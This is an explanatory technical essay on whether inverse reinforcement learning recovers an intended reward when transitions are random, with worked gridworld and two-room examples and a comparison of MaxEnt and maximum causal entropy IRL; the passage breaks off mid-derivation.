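# Whether Inverse Reinforcement Learning Recovers the Intended Reward in Stochastic Environments

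## Inferring a reward when actions have random outcomes

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes down the reward, a numerical score for what an agent does, and an algorithm searches for behaviour that earns a high total. In IRL, a researcher watches a demonstrator, either a person or a program, and looks for the reward that would explain what it did. Economists have worked on much the same problem since the 1980s under the name dynamic discrete choice, and Rawat and Rust (2026) survey both literatures in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. In the largest application they know of, engineers fitted a reward for route choice to 110 million Google Maps trips and improved the quality of the recommended routes by 16 to 24 percent. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora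 and Doshi, 2018) describes an earlier success, in which researchers learned an expert pilot's preferences over 24 features of helicopter flight and used them to train a helicopter to fly advanced manoeuvres.

The drivers' actual reward is unknown, so better routes do not show that the fitted reward matches it. Random outcomes make the reward harder to infer, because a demonstrator who avoids a place may dislike it or may only fear slipping from there into somewhere worse.

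### States, actions and slips

Most IRL work models the demonstrator's situation as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities T(s′|s,a), a reward r(s,a), and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. T(s′|s,a) is the probability of moving to state s′ after taking action a in state s, and each step of delay multiplies a reward by γ. "Markov" means that the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action.

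The usual toy example is a gridworld, a board on which an agent moves one cell at a time up, down, left or right. The designer makes it random by adding a slip probability p, so that a move goes where the agent intended with probability 1 − p and somewhere else with probability p. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) uses this kind of noise to generate new environments for testing learned rewards.

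A policy π(a|s) gives the probability of each action in each state. Its value V(s) is the expected discounted total of reward, r(s₀,a₀) + γr(s₁,a₁) + γ²r(s₂,a₂) + …, for an agent that starts in s and follows π. The Q-value of an action is what the agent can expect if it takes that action now and follows π afterwards:

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σₛ′ T(s′|s,a) V(s′)

The transition probabilities enter only as the weights in that average, but they can change which action is best. For example, suppose an agent is one step from the end of a game. The cell above holds a prize worth 10, the cell to the left is a pit worth −10, and the cells to the right and below are plain floor worth 5. Moving has no reward or penalty of its own, and γ is 0.9. With probability p, the agent slips to one side or the other of its aim, with equal chance. At p = 0.2, "up" is worth 0.9 × (0.8 × 10 + 0.1 × (−10) + 0.1 × 5) =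 6.75 and "right" is worth 4.95. At p = 0.5, "up" is worth 3.375 and "right" is worth 5.625. The best move changes from "up" to "right" as p rises past 1/3, even though the rewards stay the same.

### Hard-optimal and soft-optimal behaviour

A hard-optimal policy always takes an action with the highest Q-value, so V(s) = maxₐ Q(s,a). Unless there is a tie, it takes the same action every time it visits a state. Real demonstrators usually vary their actions, and a model that gives many of those actions zero probability is of little use for inferring the reward.

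A soft-optimal policy takes better actions more often without taking them always. It maximises expected reward plus a bonus of λ times the entropy of the policy in each state visited, where the entropy −Σₐ π(a|s) log π(a|s) is largest when the agent picks all actions equally often. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, derive the solution, known as the soft Bellman equations:

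Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σₛ′ T(s′|s,a) V(s′)

V(s) = λ log Σₐ exp(Q(s,a)/λ)

π(a|s) = exp((Q(s,a) − V(s))/λ)

The middle line is a smoothed maximum. It lies between the largest Q-value and that value plus λ times the logarithm of the number of actions. As λ shrinks to zero the policy becomes hard-optimal, and as λ grows it approaches an even spread over the actions. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves for λ = 1 that the equations have exactly one bounded solution, so going forwards there is no ambiguity: one reward gives one soft-optimal policy. For the agent between the prize and the pit, with λ = 1, they give these frequencies:

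| Action | Q at p = 0.2 | Frequency at p = 0.2 | Q at p = 0.5 | Frequency at p = 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Up (prize) | 6.75 | 84% | 3.375 | 9% |
| Right (floor) | 4.95 | 14% | 5.625 | 89% |
| Down (floor) | 3.15 | 2% | 1.125 | 1% |
| Left (pit) | −5.85 | under 0.001% | −1.125 | 0.1% |

Raising λ to 5 at p = 0.2 makes the choice frequencies more even, at 44, 31, 21 and 4 percent. Only the ratio of λ to the reward scale matters, since multiplying both by ten leaves every frequency unchanged.

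### The inverse problem

Arora and Doshi define the IRL problem as finding the reward that best explains a demonstrator's policy, or a set of recorded sequences of states and actions, given an MDP without its reward. The main obstacle is that even unlimited data leaves the reward undetermined. Cao and colleagues point out that if the recording is long enough and every action keeps turning up in every state, counting yields both the policy and the transition probabilities. The share of visits to s on which the demonstrator took a converges to π(a|s), and the share of those occasions that led to s′ converges to T(s′|s,a).

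A large set of rewards makes the observed policy optimal. Cao and colleagues credit Stuart Russell with seeing this in 1998, in the paper that introduced the problem of inverse reinforcement learning to machine learning. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, called it degeneracy. In the simplest case, every state and action has the same reward, so all policies get the same total and whatever the demonstrator did was optimal. Another reward in the set assigns 1 to the action the demonstrator took in each state and 0 to every other action. Ng and Russell proposed choosing rewards under which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives by as much as possible. This selects a reward, but there is no particular reason for the demonstrator's reward to be of that kind.

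Soft-optimality disposes of the constant reward, which would make the demonstrator choose all actions equally often; a single lopsided state in the data rules it out. It does not dispose of the problem. Rawat and Rust give an estimator that always fits, which in the present notation is

r̂(s,a) = λ log π(a|s)

To check it, suppose V is zero everywhere. Then Q(s,a) = λ log π(a|s), and the smoothed maximum is λ log Σₐ π(a|s) = λ log 1 = 0, as supposed. The soft-optimal policy for r̂ is therefore π itself, whatever π was, although r̂ only restates the behaviour on a logarithmic scale.

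Any IRL method must assume a relation between reward and behaviour. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) lists three common assumptions: hard-optimal behaviour, the soft-optimal behaviour of maximum causal entropy IRL, and a Bayesian variant that applies the exponential rule to a different Q-value. The problem is ill-posed under all three, but the set of rewards that fit the behaviour depends on the assumption.

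### Three kinds of randomness

"Stochastic" can refer to several things in this literature, and they have different consequences for recovery.

Demonstrations can vary because the environment's transitions are random or because the demonstrator's choices are. In a random transition, the agent aims up but slips and lands on the right. Choice noise means that the demonstrator aims up on one visit to a cell and right on another. The demonstrator chooses its action before any slip happens, so it cannot choose the slip. Maximum entropy IRL, the 2008 method, conflates the two kinds of randomness in random environments, and Rawat and Rust note that this creates a bias towards risk.

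There are two standard explanations for choice noise. One is that the demonstrator values variety for its own sake, which is what the entropy bonus amounts to. The other, which economists favour, is that the demonstrator always takes the best action, but its rewards include small private shocks that the observer cannot see. Kang proves that if the shocks follow a Gumbel (type 1 extreme value) distribution, both explanations lead to the same policy, so an observer cannot distinguish them from states and actions alone. Rawat and Rust find it unclear why a person would care about the entropy of a policy, and hidden shocks seem the more natural explanation for people.

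The reward itself can be random, so that the same action in the same state earns 2 on one occasion and 0 on another. Skalse and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, observe that an ordinary reward function gives the average of such rewards, and that many distributions share an average. A demonstrator that maximises its expected total reward treats a certain reward of 1 and an even chance of 2 or 0 as equivalent, so its behaviour cannot reveal which it faced. *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) treats transitions, policies and rewards as separate sources of randomness and tries to learn the whole distribution of rewards.

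*A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning* (Bellemare et al., 2017) lists the sources of randomness in an agent's total reward, and uses the single term "transition" for both the environment's random draw of the next state and the policy's random draw of the next action. This grouping works for predicting how widely the total will vary under a fixed policy. It would be a mistake in IRL, because only the demonstrator's choices of action carry information about its reward.

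The reward often depends on the cell where the agent lands, so a slip makes the reward random too. Cao and colleagues note that within a fixed environment, one can replace such a reward with its average over landing cells, but this average depends on the transition probabilities. A reward of 10 for landing on the prize becomes an r(s,a) of 8 for "up" when the slip probability p is 0.2 and 5 when p is 0.5, even though the prize itself is unchanged.

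### What "intended" means, and why it matters elsewhere

In a simulation, the researcher knows the intended reward because they wrote the reward function. They compute the optimal policy for it, use that policy to generate demonstrations, and can then compare the recovered reward with the original. Arora and Doshi point out that error measures based on the true reward are available only in this kind of evaluation.

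A person has no recorded reward function. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assumed an expert who tries to optimise some reward without necessarily succeeding, and this possibility of failure makes "intended" hard to define. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) reports a result of Armstrong and Mindermann that one cannot in general infer both what a demonstrator wants and how it turns wants into actions, so the observer has to get one of the two from another source. A person's intended reward is therefore the one that explains their behaviour given some account of how they decide, and a wrong account can give a wrong reward that fits the behaviour well.

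Such an account includes the person's beliefs about slips. Someone who thinks p is 0.5 will usually step right, away from the pit, even if p is really 0.2. An observer who assumes the person knows the true figure will underestimate how much the person values the prize. Rawat and Rust cite a study of professional tennis players in which the researchers assumed the reward (1 for winning the game, 0 for losing) and inferred the servers' beliefs about their chances. These beliefs were distorted enough to explain poor choices of where to serve.

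IRL doesn't need to recover the intended reward if the aim is only to copy the demonstrator in the same environment, because any reward that leads to the same policy will do. But the usual argument for learning a reward is that it transfers to new environments. Abbeel and Ng call the reward function "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". According to Arora and Doshi, Russell argued in 1998 that even a small change in transition noise can make a learned policy useless while the reward stays valid.

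Russell's argument holds for the intended reward but not for every reward that fits. The check on r̂ = λ log π never used the transition probabilities, so r̂ leads to the same policy in every environment. If r̂ is fitted to the agent beside the pit at p = 0.2, it predicts that the agent will still aim for the prize 84 percent of the time at p = 0.5, when the true figure is 9 percent. All the data from the first environment would have confirmed r̂, but it predicts the agent's behavior in the second no better than a list of past actions does.

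Economists know this problem as the Lucas critique. Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that people's decision rules shift when the government changes its policy, so a model built on the old rules will mispredict the effect of the change. Cao and colleagues apply this argument to IRL. They note that valid predictions in a changed environment may require the agents' actual reward, while imitation needs only a reward that fits their behavior. Rawat and Rust give the example of a self-driving car whose designers infer its reward from city traffic. If they fail to separate what drivers want from how city traffic behaves, the car may do well in the city but fail on country roads.

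### A two-room environment

The gridworld example ends after one move, which keeps the arithmetic short but leaves out the future. A slightly larger environment brings the future in and is still small enough to work out by hand. It has two rooms, A and B. Each step that begins in B earns a reward of 1, and each step that begins in A earns 0, whatever the action. In either room the demonstrator can "aim for A" or "aim for B", and aiming for the room it is already in amounts to trying to stay. Each action misses with slip probability p, between 0 and 1/2, and a miss puts the demonstrator in the other room from the one it aimed for. The Q-values are

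Q(s, aim for A) = r(s) + γ[(1 − p)V(A) + pV(B)]

Q(s, aim for B) = r(s) + γ[(1 − p)V(B) + pV(A)]

with r(A) = 0 and r(B) = 1. An observer who does not know this reward, or that it ignores the action, has four numbers to find, one for each pairing of a room with an action.

The observer also needs a record of which room the demonstrator aimed for at each step. Suppose that four steps in five end in B. The demonstrator may always aim for B and slip with probability 0.2, aim for B 90 percent of the time and slip with probability 0.125, or never slip and aim for A 20 percent of the time. A list of the rooms visited fits all three explanations equally well, so each entry in the data has to include the current room, the action and the next room.

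## Deciding what counts as recovering the reward

Suppose the intended reward in the two-room environment is 0 for each step that begins in A and 1 for each step that begins in B, but an IRL method infers 5 and 7 from a demonstrator's behaviour. An agent that maximises the inferred reward will still aim for B at every slip probability below 1/2, just as it would with the intended reward. Whether this counts as recovery depends on what the researcher wants to use the reward for.

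Copying a demonstrator requires only a reward that leads to the same policy. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, 2025) focuses mainly on the harder task of finding out what the demonstrator wants, which requires the inferred preferences to be as faithful as possible. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) measures success at imitation and at recovering the reward separately. For imitation, it compares the probabilities of whole trajectories under the demonstrator and under the imitator. For the reward, it measures the error in the reward's parameters, weighted by the curvature of the loss that the method minimises. In directions where the loss is flat, the data cannot distinguish one parameter value from another, and errors add nothing to the weighted total. The weighted error can therefore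 be small even when the inferred reward is far from the intended one.

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* gives a general test. Let f(R) be the data that a reward R would produce, and g(R) whatever the researcher wants to compute from the reward, such as an optimal policy. The data are good enough for that purpose if f(R₁) = f(R₂) always implies g(R₁) = g(R₂). Less demanding purposes accept more rewards as correct. These are the usual standards, from strictest to loosest:

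| Standard | Rewards that pass | What they are good for |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exact equality | R only | Everything |
| Up to a constant | R + c | Everything, if the task never ends |
| Up to positive scale as well | kR + c, with k > 0 | Finding the best policy in any environment; comparing the sizes of differences in reward |
| Up to potential shaping as well | kR + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), for any function Φ | Finding the best policy under any transition probabilities, with the same γ |
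| Same ordering of policies | Any reward that ranks all policies as R does in the original environment | Planning in that environment, even when the best policy is out of reach |
| Same optimal policies | Any reward with the same best actions in the original environment | Copying a hard-optimal demonstrator there |

### Constants and scale

In a task that never ends, adding c to every reward adds c/(1 − γ) to the value of every policy, so the ranking of policies stays the same. If the agent can influence when the task ends, adding a constant can change the ranking. For example, an agent that loses 1 on every step until it reaches an exit will hurry to the exit. If we add 2 to the reward for each step, the agent earns 1 for every step it stays, so it avoids the exit.

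A reward known only up to scale identifies the best policy, but it does not predict how often a soft-optimal demonstrator will choose it. In the two rooms, the chance of landing in B depends on the agent's aim and not on where it starts, so being in B is worth 1 more than being in A. With p = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, aiming for B raises the chance of landing there from 0.1 to 0.9, and is worth 0.9 × 0.8 × 1 = 0.72 more than aiming for A. With λ = 1, the demonstrator aims for B 67 percent of the time. The recovered rewards of 5 and 7 double the difference to 1.44, which raises the predicted frequency to 81 percent.

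Without the constant, a researcher cannot tell whether the intended reward for a room was positive, negative or zero. The 5 for room A might suggest that the demonstrator likes A, when the intended reward there was 0. The researcher can still compare the sizes of the differences between rewards. With a third room, C, they could tell whether the step up from A to B was twice as large as the step from B to C.

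### Potential shaping

Potential shaping assigns a number Φ(s), called a potential, to every state and changes the reward to

R′(s,a,s′) = R(s,a,s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Potential shaping adds the discounted potential of the state the agent enters to the reward for each step, and subtracts the potential of the state it leaves. Along a trajectory s₀, s₁, s₂, …, the terms added to the return are γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀), then γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁), and so on. The intermediate potentials cancel, so after n steps only γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀) is left, and its first term goes to zero as n grows. The return of every trajectory from s₀ therefore falls by exactly Φ(s₀).

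The cancellation happens on each trajectory separately, before averaging, so it does not depend on the trajectories' probabilities. This is why shaping preserves optimal policies under all transition probabilities, a result that Skalse and colleagues credit to Ng, Harada and Russell (1999). They show that shaping also preserves soft-optimal policies, since it lowers every Q-value in a state by the same amount. Adding a constant to the reward is a special case of shaping in which Φ is the same in every state. In tasks that end, they require Φ to be zero in the final states, which rules this case out.

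Skalse proves that two rewards differ only by shaping and positive scale exactly when they give the same ordering of all probability distributions over trajectories from a given state. These distributions include every one that a policy could produce under any transition probabilities, so meeting this standard is enough for transfer. The standard is very slightly stricter than transfer requires. If a reward is nonzero for only one action in one state, changing how it depends on the next state can amount to rescaling it by a different factor in each environment, which does not change the ordering of policies.

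Shaping can still make a reward misleading to read. With γ = 0.9, setting Φ(A) = 0 and Φ(B) = 1 turns the intended reward of 1 for starting a step in B into a reward of 0.9 for landing in B, which reflects the same preference but arrives one step earlier. Setting Φ(B) = −2 instead gives a reward of −1.8 for entering B from A, 1.2 for staying in B, 3 for leaving B, and 0 for staying in A. A reader would probably conclude from these rewards that the demonstrator wants to leave B, although the best policy under them is still always to aim for B.

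The cancellation also depends on γ. Skalse gives the example of an agent that can go to its destination directly or through a stop on the way. If the reward for reaching the stop rises by 90 and the reward for the next leg falls by 100, the two changes cancel at γ = 0.9. At γ = 0.95, the later loss is discounted only to 95, so the route through the stop becomes worse by 5. Large enough changes in the same ratio would outweigh any real advantage of that route.

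### Successor redistribution

Random transitions add an ambiguity of their own. If an action can lead to several next states, an observer can move reward from one of them to another without affecting behaviour, provided that the expected payment for the action stays the same. Skalse and colleagues call this S′-redistribution, where S′ is the next state. The condition is

Σₛ′ T(s′|s,a) R₁(s,a,s′) = Σₛ′ T(s′|s,a) R₂(s,a,s′) for every s and a

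In the two-room example, suppose the demonstrator now receives a reward of 1 if it aims for B and lands there, and 0 if it aims for B and slips. At p = 0.1, aiming for B has an expected immediate reward of 0.9, the same as under a second reward that gives a flat 0.9 for aiming for B, wherever the demonstrator lands. The two rewards therefore give the same Q-values, and so the same behaviour from a hard-optimal or a soft-optimal demonstrator. At p = 0.3, aiming for B is worth 0.7 under the first reward but still 0.9 under the second. If aiming for A gives a flat 0.8 under both, then both rewards favour B at p = 0.1, but at p = 0.3 the first favours A and the second favours B.

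Many other reward functions fit just as well. Let x be the reward for landing in B after aiming for it, and y the reward for slipping into A. To fit the behaviour at p = 0.1, x and y need only satisfy 0.9x + 0.1y = 0.9. For the action to have an expected reward of −5 at p = 0.3, they must also satisfy 0.7x + 0.3y = −5. The solution is x = 3.85, y = −25.65, and any other target has a solution too. Skalse and colleagues prove the general result that, for every state and action whose transition probabilities differ between two environments, a reward function that fits perfectly in the first can give that action any expected reward in the second.

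Skalse illustrates the danger with a slippery gridworld in which an agent that aims right moves straight right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right, with equal probability. The other directions work the same way. One reward function gives 1 for each rightward move and −1 for each leftward move. Another gives 3 for one rightward diagonal, 1 for the other, and −1 for moving straight right, with the signs reversed on the left. The average reward for aiming right is 1 under both. Without slipping, the second function gives −1 for going right and 1 for going left, so a robot that learned it from demonstrations in the slippery gridworld would go the wrong way.

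These results hold however little the environments differ, but small differences require extreme rewards. For aiming at B to have an expected reward of −5 at p = 0.11 instead of p = 0.3, the rewards would have to be 59.9 for landing in B and −530.1 for slipping. If all rewards must lie between −1 and 1, changing p from 0.1 to 0.11 can alter the expected reward by at most 0.02. Skalse proves that even after a slight change in the transition probabilities, the remaining candidate rewards can be as far apart as possible under the STARC distance, which measures how differently two rewards rank policies. The proof adds ever larger multiples of a reward that averages zero in the first environment. If a researcher can justify a limit on the size of rewards, small differences between environments matter less than the theorem suggests.

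When outcomes are deterministic, each action has one possible next state, and the expected reward is the reward for reaching it. No other possible outcome can offset a change in that reward, so redistribution cannot change the reward of any transition that can happen, though it can change the rewards of impossible ones. At p = 0, a demonstrator that aims for B never lands in A, so a reward of −100 for landing in A fits the data as well as any other number. With that reward, if p rises to 0.1, the expected reward of aiming for B falls from 1 to 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 100 = −9.1. Deterministic demonstrations thus avoid the ambiguity in their own environment, but they do not determine the reward for a slip in another.

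One remedy is to assume that the reward depends only on the room where the demonstrator lands, not on its aim. At p = 0.1, the expected rewards for the two aims then determine the reward for each room. The assumption would be wrong for a demonstrator who minds slipping into A more than going there deliberately.

### When the average replaces the next state

Many IRL methods return a reward r(s,a) that depends only on the state and action. Skalse and colleagues note that redistribution then has nothing to act on, and that many shaping terms no longer fit the format because they depend on the next state. Averaging over next states gets round both restrictions. The table applies it to the shaped reward with Φ(B) = −2:

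| Room and aim | Reward if it lands in A | Reward if it lands in B | Average at p = 0.1 | Average at p = 0.3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In A, aims for A | 0 | −1.8 | −0.18 | −0.54 |
| In A, aims for B | 0 | −1.8 | −1.62 | −1.26 |
| In B, aims for A | 3 | 1.2 | 2.82 | 2.46 |
| In B, aims for B | 3 | 1.2 | 1.38 | 1.74 |

The column of averages at p = 0.1 is a valid r(s,a), and it explains the demonstrator's behaviour at p = 0.1 perfectly. In either room, aiming for A gives 1.44 more immediate reward. But aiming for B raises the chance of starting the next step in B by 0.8, and starting there is worth 3 more than starting in A. The discounted gain is 0.9 × 0.8 × 3 = 2.16, so aiming for B is better by 0.72, as it was under the intended reward.

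If p rises to 0.3 and the agent keeps the old averages, aiming for A still gives 1.44 more immediate reward, but aiming for B now raises the chance of landing there by only 0.4, which is worth 1.08. The agent switches to A, although B is still better under the intended reward. If the reward had been defined on the next state, the averages would have changed to those in the last column. The immediate advantage of aiming for A would have fallen to 0.72, and aiming for B would have remained better by 0.36.

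The potentials cancel under any transition probabilities only if the shaping term uses the potential of the state the agent actually enters. A term that averages over next states is computed from the original transition probabilities, so the potentials no longer cancel when those probabilities change. A recovery experiment that reports success "up to shaping" should therefore state whether its shaping term uses the actual next state or an average, because only the first is safe for transfer.

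### The ordering of policies and the optimal policy

Skalse proves that two rewards rank all policies alike in a given environment exactly when they differ only by shaping, redistribution and positive scale. Rewards that share only the same best policy can differ in many more ways. In the earlier example of the agent beside a pit, with p = 0.2, swapping two of the rewards makes the pit worth 5 and the plain floor −10. Going up to the prize is still best and still worth 6.75, but the second-best action changes from stepping right onto the floor, worth 4.95, to stepping left into the pit, worth 3.6. Skalse and colleagues recommend preserving the whole ordering of policies because learning algorithms often fail to find the best one.

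They also describe every reward that keeps the best actions the same. Each state s can have any value Ψ(s), as long as the expected reward of each best action plus the expected discounted value of the next state equals Ψ(s), and the same sum for every other action is smaller. For example, if Ψ = 0 in both rooms, aiming for B has a reward of 0 and aiming for A can have a reward of −0.001 or −1,000, so the size of the gap doesn't show how much the demonstrator prefers B.

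The same paper catalogues which changes to a reward show up in which kinds of data. Some of its main entries, with Skalse's result on the ordering of policies, are:

| What the observer knows | Shaping | Redistribution | Positive scale |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Q-values | Visible | Hidden | Visible |
| Soft-optimal policy, with λ known | Hidden | Hidden | Visible |
| Ordering of policies | Hidden | Hidden | Hidden |
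| All optimal policies | Hidden | Hidden | Hidden |
| Noisy comparisons of short stretches of behaviour | Visible | Visible, for transitions that can happen | Visible |

The last row concerns a person who compares pieces of behaviour after seeing how they turned out, and who chooses each with probability proportional to the exponential of its total reward. Given a choice between a single step and no step, with λ = 1, this person's choices depend on what is rewarded. If the reward is 1 for landing in B after aiming for it, they choose a successful step 73 percent of the time and a step that slipped 50 percent of the time. If the reward is 0.9 for aiming for B, whatever the outcome, they choose each kind of step 71 percent of the time. They can value each outcome separately because they see it before choosing, whereas a demonstrator commits to an action before any slip and so reveals only an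 average over outcomes.

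## Choosing a model of how the demonstrator acts

A researcher can infer the wrong reward if their model of the demonstrator treats lucky outcomes as choices. Maximum entropy (MaxEnt) IRL and maximum causal entropy (MCE) IRL make the same predictions when each action has only one possible outcome, but their predictions can differ sharply when outcomes are random. To keep the arithmetic short, λ is 1 throughout this section and γ is 1 unless stated otherwise, so the rewards along a trajectory are added without discounting.

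### Scoring whole trajectories

MaxEnt IRL began as a way to predict the routes of taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) described each road segment by features such as speed limit and number of lanes, and assumed that a driver's reward is a weighted sum of these features. Abbeel and Ng had shown that an imitator who matches a demonstrator's average feature totals earns the same reward, whatever the weights are. But many distributions over routes have the same averages. Ziebart and colleagues chose the one with the highest entropy because it adds no preference between routes beyond what the averages require.

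Let p(τ) be the probability of trajectory τ, and f(τ) its feature totals. The task is to maximise −Σ p(τ) log p(τ), subject to the probabilities adding up to 1 and the average of f(τ) equalling the demonstrator's. With a multiplier μ for the first constraint and a vector of multipliers θ for the second, setting the derivative with respect to each p(τ) to zero gives

−log p(τ) − 1 + θ·f(τ) + μ = 0

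and therefore

p(τ) = exp(R(τ)) / Z, where R(τ) = θ·f(τ)

The multipliers θ are the reward weights, R(τ) is the total reward of trajectory τ, and Z is the sum of exp(R(τ)) over all trajectories. Trajectories with equal rewards are equally likely, and one extra unit of reward makes a trajectory e ≈ 2.7 times as likely.

Bayesian IRL instead applies the exponential rule to single actions, using their hard-optimal Q-values. Suppose three equally good routes lead from A to B, and two of them share their first turn. The Bayesian rule gives the third route a probability of 50 percent and the other two 25 percent each, because it assigns probability at each turn. MaxEnt gives each route a third. On 7,403 held-out taxi trips, the most likely MaxEnt route matched 78.8 percent of the distance the driver covered, compared with 77.3 percent for the Bayesian rule and 72.4 percent for predicting the fastest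 route.

### Why the two models agree when outcomes are certain

Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, proposed MCE IRL, which assumes that the demonstrator follows the soft-optimal policy, log π(a|s) = Q(s,a) − V(s). If each action has only one possible next state s′, this becomes

log π(a|s) = r(s,a) + V(s′) − V(s)

When we sum over a trajectory, the V(s′) from each step cancels the V(s) from the next, leaving log p(τ) = R(τ) − V(s₀). This is the MaxEnt formula with Z = exp(V(s₀)). *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) proves the result for any deterministic environment with a fixed starting state.

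When outcomes are random, the policy depends on the average of V(s′), which doesn't cancel the value of the state that the demonstrator actually reaches. Writing E[V(s′)] for that average, the probability of a trajectory under MCE IRL is

log p(τ) = R(τ) + Σ log T(s′|s,a) − V(s₀) − Σ (V(s′) − E[V(s′)])

The last sum measures luck, meaning how far each outcome exceeded its average. MCE IRL subtracts this sum, so lucky outcomes alone do not make a trajectory more likely.

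### Paying for luck

To extend MaxEnt to random environments, the 2008 paper multiplies in the transition probabilities:

p(τ) ≈ exp(R(τ)) × Π T(s′|s,a) / Z

The probability of any real trajectory also contains the extra factors, but moving them inside the exponential gives exp(R(τ) + Σ log T(s′|s,a)). The modelled agent can therefore choose any possible outcome, with a penalty of minus the logarithm of its probability. The penalty is log 2 ≈ 0.69 units of reward for winning a coin flip and 13.8 for a one-in-a-million outcome. If the one-in-a-million outcome is worth 20 units more than the alternatives, the agent gains by choosing it despite the penalty. Gleave and Toyer point out that no real policy can give a trajectory a higher probability than that of its least likely transition. Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues (2018), in *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning*, call the added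 logarithms a bias term and count them among the main theoretical drawbacks of MaxEnt.

Gleave and Toyer illustrate the fault with RiskyPath, a four-state environment simplified from an example in Ziebart's 2010 thesis, *Modeling Purposeful Adaptive Behavior with the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*. The agent starts in s0. A safe move takes it to a waypoint, s1, and from there to the goal, s2. A risky move takes it straight to the goal or to a disaster state, s3, with equal chance. Each visit to the goal is worth 1, each visit to the disaster state is worth −100, and the other states are worth 0. The agent cannot leave the goal or the disaster state. After two moves, there are three possible trajectories:

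| Trajectory | Total reward | MaxEnt weight | MaxEnt probability | MCE probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lucky: s0, s2, s2 | 2 | e²/2 ≈ 3.69 | 58% | almost 0 |
| Safe: s0, s1, s2 | 1 | e ≈ 2.72 | 42% | almost 100% |
| Disaster: s0, s3, s3 | −200 | e⁻²⁰⁰/2 | almost 0 | almost 0 |

MaxEnt predicts that the agent reaches the goal early 58 percent of the time, which no policy can achieve. Even an agent that always takes the risk reaches the goal early only half the time and lands in the disaster state the other half. If the goal were worth 10, MaxEnt would predict early arrival 99.99 percent of the time. Under MCE IRL, the risky move is worth ½ × 2 + ½ × (−200) = −99 and the safe move is worth 1, so the risky move has a probability of about e⁻¹⁰⁰.

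Discounting can change the MaxEnt prediction. The lucky trajectory has a return of γ + γ² and the safe one γ², so the lucky one is more likely whenever γ exceeds log 2 ≈ 0.69. Gleave and Toyer write that the modelled agent takes the risk when γ is small enough, but if the goal gives a reward on every visit, γ must instead be large enough.

The two models differ in how they value an action with random outcomes:

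MaxEnt: Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + log Σₛ′ T(s′|s,a) exp(V(s′))

MCE: Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + Σₛ′ T(s′|s,a) V(s′)

MaxEnt averages the exponentials of the values, so the best outcome dominates the average. The risky move therefore gets a value of 2 − log 2 ≈ 1.31, and this would stay about the same if the disaster were ten times worse.

The 2008 formula approximates a more careful model, in which the outcome of every action is drawn at random in advance and the agent then chooses among the trajectories that remain possible. In RiskyPath, the risky move would succeed in half of these draws, and the agent then takes it with probability e²/(e² + e), or 73 percent. In the other half it plays safe. Overall, it takes the risky move and succeeds 37 percent of the time, and it never meets disaster because it knows the outcome before it moves. The approximation also assumes that Z is the same for every draw, but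 here Z is 10.1 when the risky move would succeed and 2.7 when it wouldn't.

### Counting only the demonstrator's choices

Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey fix this problem by preventing future states from influencing earlier actions. The entropy of a whole trajectory is the entropy of the outcomes given the actions plus the entropy of the actions given the current states. Maximising the total therefore gives a bonus to actions with uncertain results. MCE IRL maximises only the entropy of the actions, called causal entropy, subject to the same matching of feature totals, and the solution is the soft-optimal policy. Ziebart and colleagues also prove that, among all models that use each state only once it has occurred, this one has the smallest worst-case prediction error, measured by log-loss, given the feature totals.

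To fit the reward weights θ, the researcher starts from any guess and repeats three steps:

1. Work backwards from the last step, where Q(s,a) is just the reward. Apply the soft Bellman equations at each step to get the policy there and the Q-values one step earlier.
2. Work forwards from the starting state. Multiply by the policy and the transition probabilities to find how likely each state and action is at each step, then add up the expected features.
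3. Subtract these expected totals from the demonstrator's average totals, and move θ a small distance in the direction of the difference.

The weights stop changing when the totals match. With γ below 1, both sets of totals discount later steps.

In RiskyPath, we can use one feature per state, so that each weight is the reward of a state. Suppose the demonstrator always plays safe and all weights start at zero. Both moves are then worth the same, so the policy takes each half the time, with an expected 0.5 visits to s1, 1 to s2 and 0.5 to s3. The demonstrator's visit counts are 1, 1 and 0. A step of size 1 raises the reward of s1 to 0.5, lowers that of s3 to −0.5 and leaves the goal at 0. The safe move is now worth 0.5 and the risky one −0.5, so the next policy plays safe 73 percent of the time. Because this demonstrator never takes the risk, the weights would keep growing, and the researcher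 has to stop the updates or add a penalty for large weights.

### Explaining a cautious demonstrator

To infer a reward from the same demonstrator with MaxEnt, write r₁, r₂ and r₃ for the unknown rewards of the waypoint, the goal and the disaster state. The probability of the safe trajectory is

1 / (1 + ½exp(r₂ − r₁) + ½exp(2r₃ − r₁ − r₂))

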